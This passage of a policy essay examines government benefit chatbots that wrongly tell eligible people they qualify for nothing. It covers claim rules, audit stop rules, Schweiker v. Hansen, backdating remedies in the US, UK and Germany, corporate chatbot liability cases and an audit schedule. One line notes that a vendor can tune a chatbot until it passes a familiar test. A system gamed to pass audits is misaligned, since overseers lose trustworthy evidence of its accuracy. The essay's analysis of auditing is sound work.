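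The German rule might have helped Carol when the phone agent sent her to a lunch club, depending on what she said. In Germany, people can make a claim by phone or email, without a form, and the agency must go by what they really want, whatever words they use. But simply asking for information isn't a claim. "I need help paying for food" might be one, while "would I qualify for anything?" probably isn't. If an entitlement looks obvious, the employment agency's staff must tell the person they can claim, and record having done so. A public body could program a phone agent or chatbot to do the same, and to ask "Do you want to apply?" whenever it isn't clear whether the person is making a claim.

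Forwarding takes staff time, means passing personal details between offices, and sometimes fails. IAW, a German research institute, points to court cases in which agencies did not forward claims properly. It adds that each agency generally advises only on its own benefits, so people who don't know which office they need may have to file several claims.

### A record, a person and a stop rule

The remaining repairs depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong, which is easier with a dated record. After any answer about eligibility, the tool should offer the user a page to keep, with the date, the facts they gave, the reply and the exceptions it didn't check. SNAP offers a precedent, since a state that accepts spoken signatures must promptly send the household a written copy of its application and explain how to correct it.

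The agency can make the page trustworthy without storing the conversation. Its software can add a short code calculated from the text and a secret key. If anyone changes a word, the code no longer matches. The main weakness is that many people will lose the page or never save it, and someone who shares a phone with a violent partner may have good reason not to save it.

A staff member who is easy to reach can catch mistakes while the applicant is still in contact. In the Pennsylvania letter trial, far more callers applied when a charity's staff helped them than when they reached the state's ordinary line. Offering everyone a call would be expensive, so an agency could start with people who have just had a discouraging answer. If there were 6,000 of them a year and a quarter accepted a ten-minute call, the calls would take 250 hours, or about a seventh of one full-time job. The staff member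 who calls must be able to file the application for them, or the call may only repeat what the chatbot said.

A stop rule suspends the tool when it fails an audit. The rule protects only future users, but without one an agency can argue for months about whether a bad result is bad enough to justify suspending the tool. Suppose the agency runs 300 test conversations a week with eligible households, can tolerate a false "not eligible" in 2% of them (about six), and suspends the tool at 12 or more. If the true rate stays at 2%, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once a year. If the rate rises to 5%, the probability of suspension is 82% in the first week and 97% within two weeks.

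These figures assume that mistakes are scattered at random, but one broken rule can cause a wrong answer in every conversation about one kind of household and still leave the total below 12. The agency therefore needs a separate trigger, such as a false "not eligible" in more than half the conversations about any one household.

Switching the tool off also deprives people of its good answers. The agency can limit this loss by switching off only the answers about eligibility and showing the application form and a phone number instead. The agency should name the official who can do this and make sure the vendor's contract allows it.

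### The woman who asked and didn't file

None of this compensates anyone the tool has already turned away, and in the leading American case, *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a claimant who had been wrongly turned away. Hansen visited a Social Security office on 12 June 1974 to ask about "mother's insurance benefits". Don Connelly, a field representative, spoke to her for about 15 minutes and wrongly told her that she wasn't eligible. The agency's handbook instructed staff to recommend a written application to anyone unsure of their eligibility, but Connelly didn't, and Hansen left without filing.

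She learned in May 1975 that the advice was wrong, applied, and received benefits along with 12 months of back payments, the most the law allowed. If she had applied in June 1974, the 12 months would have reached back to mid-1973, so the bad advice cost her about a year of benefits. Two lower courts awarded her the money, but the Supreme Court reversed them without hearing argument.

The majority reasoned that Congress had made payment conditional on filing an application, and that courts must respect the conditions Congress sets for spending public money. The handbook ran to 13 volumes and had no legal force. In the majority's view, the written application rule would mean little if every mistake by staff who answer countless spoken questions could bind the government. It also thought that Connelly's mistake had not led to any failure to act that Hansen "could not correct at any time".

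Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, replied that this ignored why she hadn't filed. The agency had given Connelly the job of advising people, and those who don't know the law inevitably rely heavily on such advice. Marshall is right about this, because although Hansen could have ignored the advice, she had no reason to think it was wrong. The majority's argument about money is harder to answer, because a court that enforces an official's mistake may spend money the legislature never approved. The U.S. Department of Justice made the point more strongly in a later brief, arguing that enforcing officials' misstatements would override the statutes Congress had passed.

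If a human official's "no" didn't bind the government, a chatbot's presumably wouldn't either. The justices left open whether "affirmative misconduct" might bind it. An agency that kept using a tool after it failed an audit would find it harder to call the next wrong answer a minor lapse, but that argument is too uncertain to count on.

### Backdating after bad advice

In 1989, too late for Hansen, Congress passed a remedy for people like her, and the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Application Date Based on Misinformation* (1994) put it into regulations. If wrong, misleading or incomplete information from an employee caused someone not to apply, the agency treats their application as filed on the day they got the information, or on the day they met the other conditions if that was later.

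One example in the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* closely resembles Carol's case. Ms. Hill is 22 and too ill to work. An employee tells her that she needs 20 quarters of work to qualify for disability insurance and has only 16, overlooking a special rule for people who become disabled before 31. A year later she reads about the rule in an article. Once she applies, she can ask for the earlier filing date.

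A chatbot's answer probably wouldn't count. The regulation requires the information to come from "one of our employees", and neither it nor the manual mentions chatbots. When the Social Security Administration wanted a parallel rule to cover embassy staff, it named them. The manual also excludes general information on the agency's website because such information doesn't cover exceptions. That exclusion might not apply to a reply based on Ms. Hill's own age and work record, but she would still have to show that software is an employee.

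America.gov raises a further difficulty, because the General Services Administration runs it and information from other government agencies doesn't count. If the site gave Ms. Hill the same wrong answer, she could lose on both grounds. The remedy doesn't cover SNAP.

Britain's rule is narrower. Since 1997, late claims for jobseeker's allowance have been backdated by up to three months if "an officer" of the Department for Work and Pensions gave the claimant information that led him to believe a claim would fail. The Upper Tribunal's *AB v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (JSA)* (2018) shows how strictly judges can read those words. A man had been offered a job as a taxi driver but couldn't start until a criminal records check came back. An adviser at A4e, a company running an employment scheme for the department, wrongly told him to stop claiming in the meantime. The offer fell through,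 and he asked for backdated benefit.

Judge Wright dismissed his appeal. The test was who gave the information, not whom the man reasonably believed he was dealing with, and the department had not given A4e the job of deciding claims or explaining who was entitled to benefit. A chatbot that the department itself used to explain entitlement would be a closer case. *Use of computers*, a section of the Social Security Act 1998, lists officers and computers separately as makers of decisions, which counts against treating the chatbot's information as an officer's. The same section requires an officer to be responsible for the computer, which counts in favour. But the section concerns decisions, not advice, so neither provision settles the question.

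Universal Credit, which has replaced several older benefits for working-age people, offers still less. Its claims and payments regulations (2013) allow about a month's extension for listed reasons such as disability, illness or an official computer system that isn't working. Bad advice from an officer isn't one of them. A claimant can therefore get extra time if the website was down, but not if it gave her false information.

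German courts have developed the most generous remedy in principle, which puts people in the position they would have been in with correct advice. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 14 SGB I Beratung* (2019) lists three conditions. The agency must have breached a duty, such as its duty to advise, the breach must have caused a loss of benefit, and the agency must be able to correct the loss through a lawful act that fits the purpose of the law. For example, the agency may be able to treat a late application as timely, but it can't treat someone as having been available for work when she wasn't.

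The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault, according to *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. This would help someone misled by a chatbot, because the agency has a duty to give correct and complete advice, whatever tool it uses. Leaflets alone don't satisfy that duty, which would weaken an agency's argument that its chatbot is just an electronic leaflet. There seems to be no reported German ruling on the point. Suing for damages instead would be harder, because that requires fault and a breach of duty by a natural person.

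A wrong answer from another body's website may not count in Germany either. In a case reported by DGUV, the umbrella body for German accident insurers, a regional court held that a city's duty to accept claims didn't make the city part of the paying agency's process.

To compare the rules, suppose someone becomes eligible for 100 a month on 1 January, is wrongly told that day that she is not eligible, and files a claim either 18 months or six years later. The middle columns show how much back pay she gets if an official gave the wrong answer.

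| Rule | Files after 18 months | Files after six years | Does a chatbot's answer count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | 1,800 | 7,200 | Probably not |
| UK jobseeker's allowance | 300 | 300 | Unclear |
| UK Universal Credit | 0 | 0 | No, and neither does an officer's |
| Germany | 1,800 | 4,800 | Probably, if the agency runs it |

All these remedies require her to discover the mistake, and she may also have to prove it. Social Security won't accept her word alone. It prefers written evidence, such as a document it addressed to her, and a verifiable page from a chatbot might come close to that. Without written evidence, a manager follows the manual and assesses how likely it is that an employee gave the wrong information. For a chatbot, last month's audit would be excellent evidence of how likely such a mistake was. If the tool was turning away people over 60 in April, the agency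 should generally believe a 67-year-old woman who says it turned her away that month.

### Companies and their chatbots

Courts have recently been much tougher on companies. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the airline blamed the chatbot for what it had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled against the airline.

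A German appeal court in Hamm ruled similarly on 12 May 2026. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had described its two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they weren't. The court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not yet final in June and the clinic could appeal.

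A Munich court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries, in another ruling that was not final. The Star's *Court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) reports that the judges rejected the argument that readers could have looked further. That is relevant to official tools that tell people to double-check, but America.gov, unlike Google's summary, indicates that it might be unreliable.

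These rulings make it hard to argue that a chatbot, rather than its operator, is responsible for what it says, but they don't get Carol her food money. The German courts ordered the companies to stop making the statements, and neither case involved someone who had lost a benefit by believing them. Moffatt's case is the closest parallel, because he relied on an answer and lost money. But he was a customer, and the airline had to pay him out of its own funds. Carol, like Hansen, would be asking a court for public money that the law pays only to people who have applied.

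The better solution is for legislatures to treat an answer from any tool a public body provides as if an employee had given it. In the United States, Congress might have to do this itself, since Social Security's manual describes the statute as covering misinformation from employees. The change wouldn't make anyone newly eligible, and people would receive only what they would have been paid if they had filed on time.

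### More claims, longer queues, less advice

Some people who use a right to file will have no chance of getting the benefit. If the boxes under the chatbot's answers bring in 1,000 extra applications and staff spend an hour on each, the extra work will fill more than half of one person's working year. An agency that doesn't hire anyone will take those hours from other applicants. Reserving a date helps a little, because some people will drop out once they have read the rules properly. An office in Missouri's condition should add interviewers before the boxes, or at least at the same time.

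Another objection is that agencies that have to pay for bad advice will stop giving any. The Supreme Court took this seriously in *Hansen*, quoting its warning in an earlier case that punishing officials for breaking internal rules might lead to "fewer and less protective regulations".

This objection is weaker in Germany, where an agency can also be liable for failing to give advice. It must advise anyone who asks and sometimes must volunteer advice, so withdrawing the chatbot doesn't end its liability. The objection is stronger where no such duty exists. Legislators could reduce the risk by exempting an agency from further penalties if it finds a mistake itself, publishes it and pays the people affected.

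A chatbot can misinform far more people than Connelly, who misinformed one woman. Pennsylvania's screener rejected every test household for subsidised child care. Backdating all the real claims lost to such an error could cost a great deal, and a legislature may want a cap. But a larger bill also means that eligible families lost more, and an agency that tests every week will catch the error while the bill is still small.

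### Who should audit, and what they should publish

The team that runs the tool should test it constantly, but somebody else should check the team. A state auditor or an inspector general is the natural choice, because they can demand records and don't answer to the tool's owner. Legal aid groups should also have access, since they meet the people whom the tests miss. A reasonable timetable depends on how quickly each thing can change:

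| Test | Who does it | How often | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to known households | The agency | Weekly, and after any change to the model, its instructions or the benefit rules | False "not eligible" rates by group and language |
| Answers to households the agency hasn't seen | An outside auditor | Yearly, once new income limits apply | The households, the answer key and the replies |
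| Every exit, followed as a claimant would | An outside auditor with legal aid groups | Twice a year | Where people leave, and how many |
| Hidden or swapped labels for staff | The agency with an outside analyst | Yearly, and after a change to the tool | The label's effect on refusals |
| Estimate of lost claims | Independent researchers | In the first year, then every two or three years | The range and the comparison used |

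The auditor needs test households that the agency hasn't seen, because a vendor can adjust a chatbot until it passes a familiar test. Publishing the households after the test lets outsiders check the scoring, and the auditor can write new ones for the next year. Publishing them does little to help dishonest applicants, since the eligibility rules are already public.

Some agencies will prefer to publish less. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, found that secrecy about the Department for Work and Pensions' algorithms made it difficult to understand why people were getting wrong decisions. The department said it automated only some of the steps, not the decisions themselves. Secrecy can also be a legal risk, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, because claimants may be able to challenge a lack of transparency in itself.

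The agency should also publish a notice whenever it finds that the tool has been turning eligible people away. If the service keeps no record of conversations, a notice is the only way to reach the people it misled. The notice should quote the wrong answer, give the dates and describe who is likely to have seen it, for example "people over 60 who asked about SNAP between 3 March and 12 May". It should explain how to file and ask for the earlier date. The agency should post the notice online and send it to food pantries, libraries and pharmacies.
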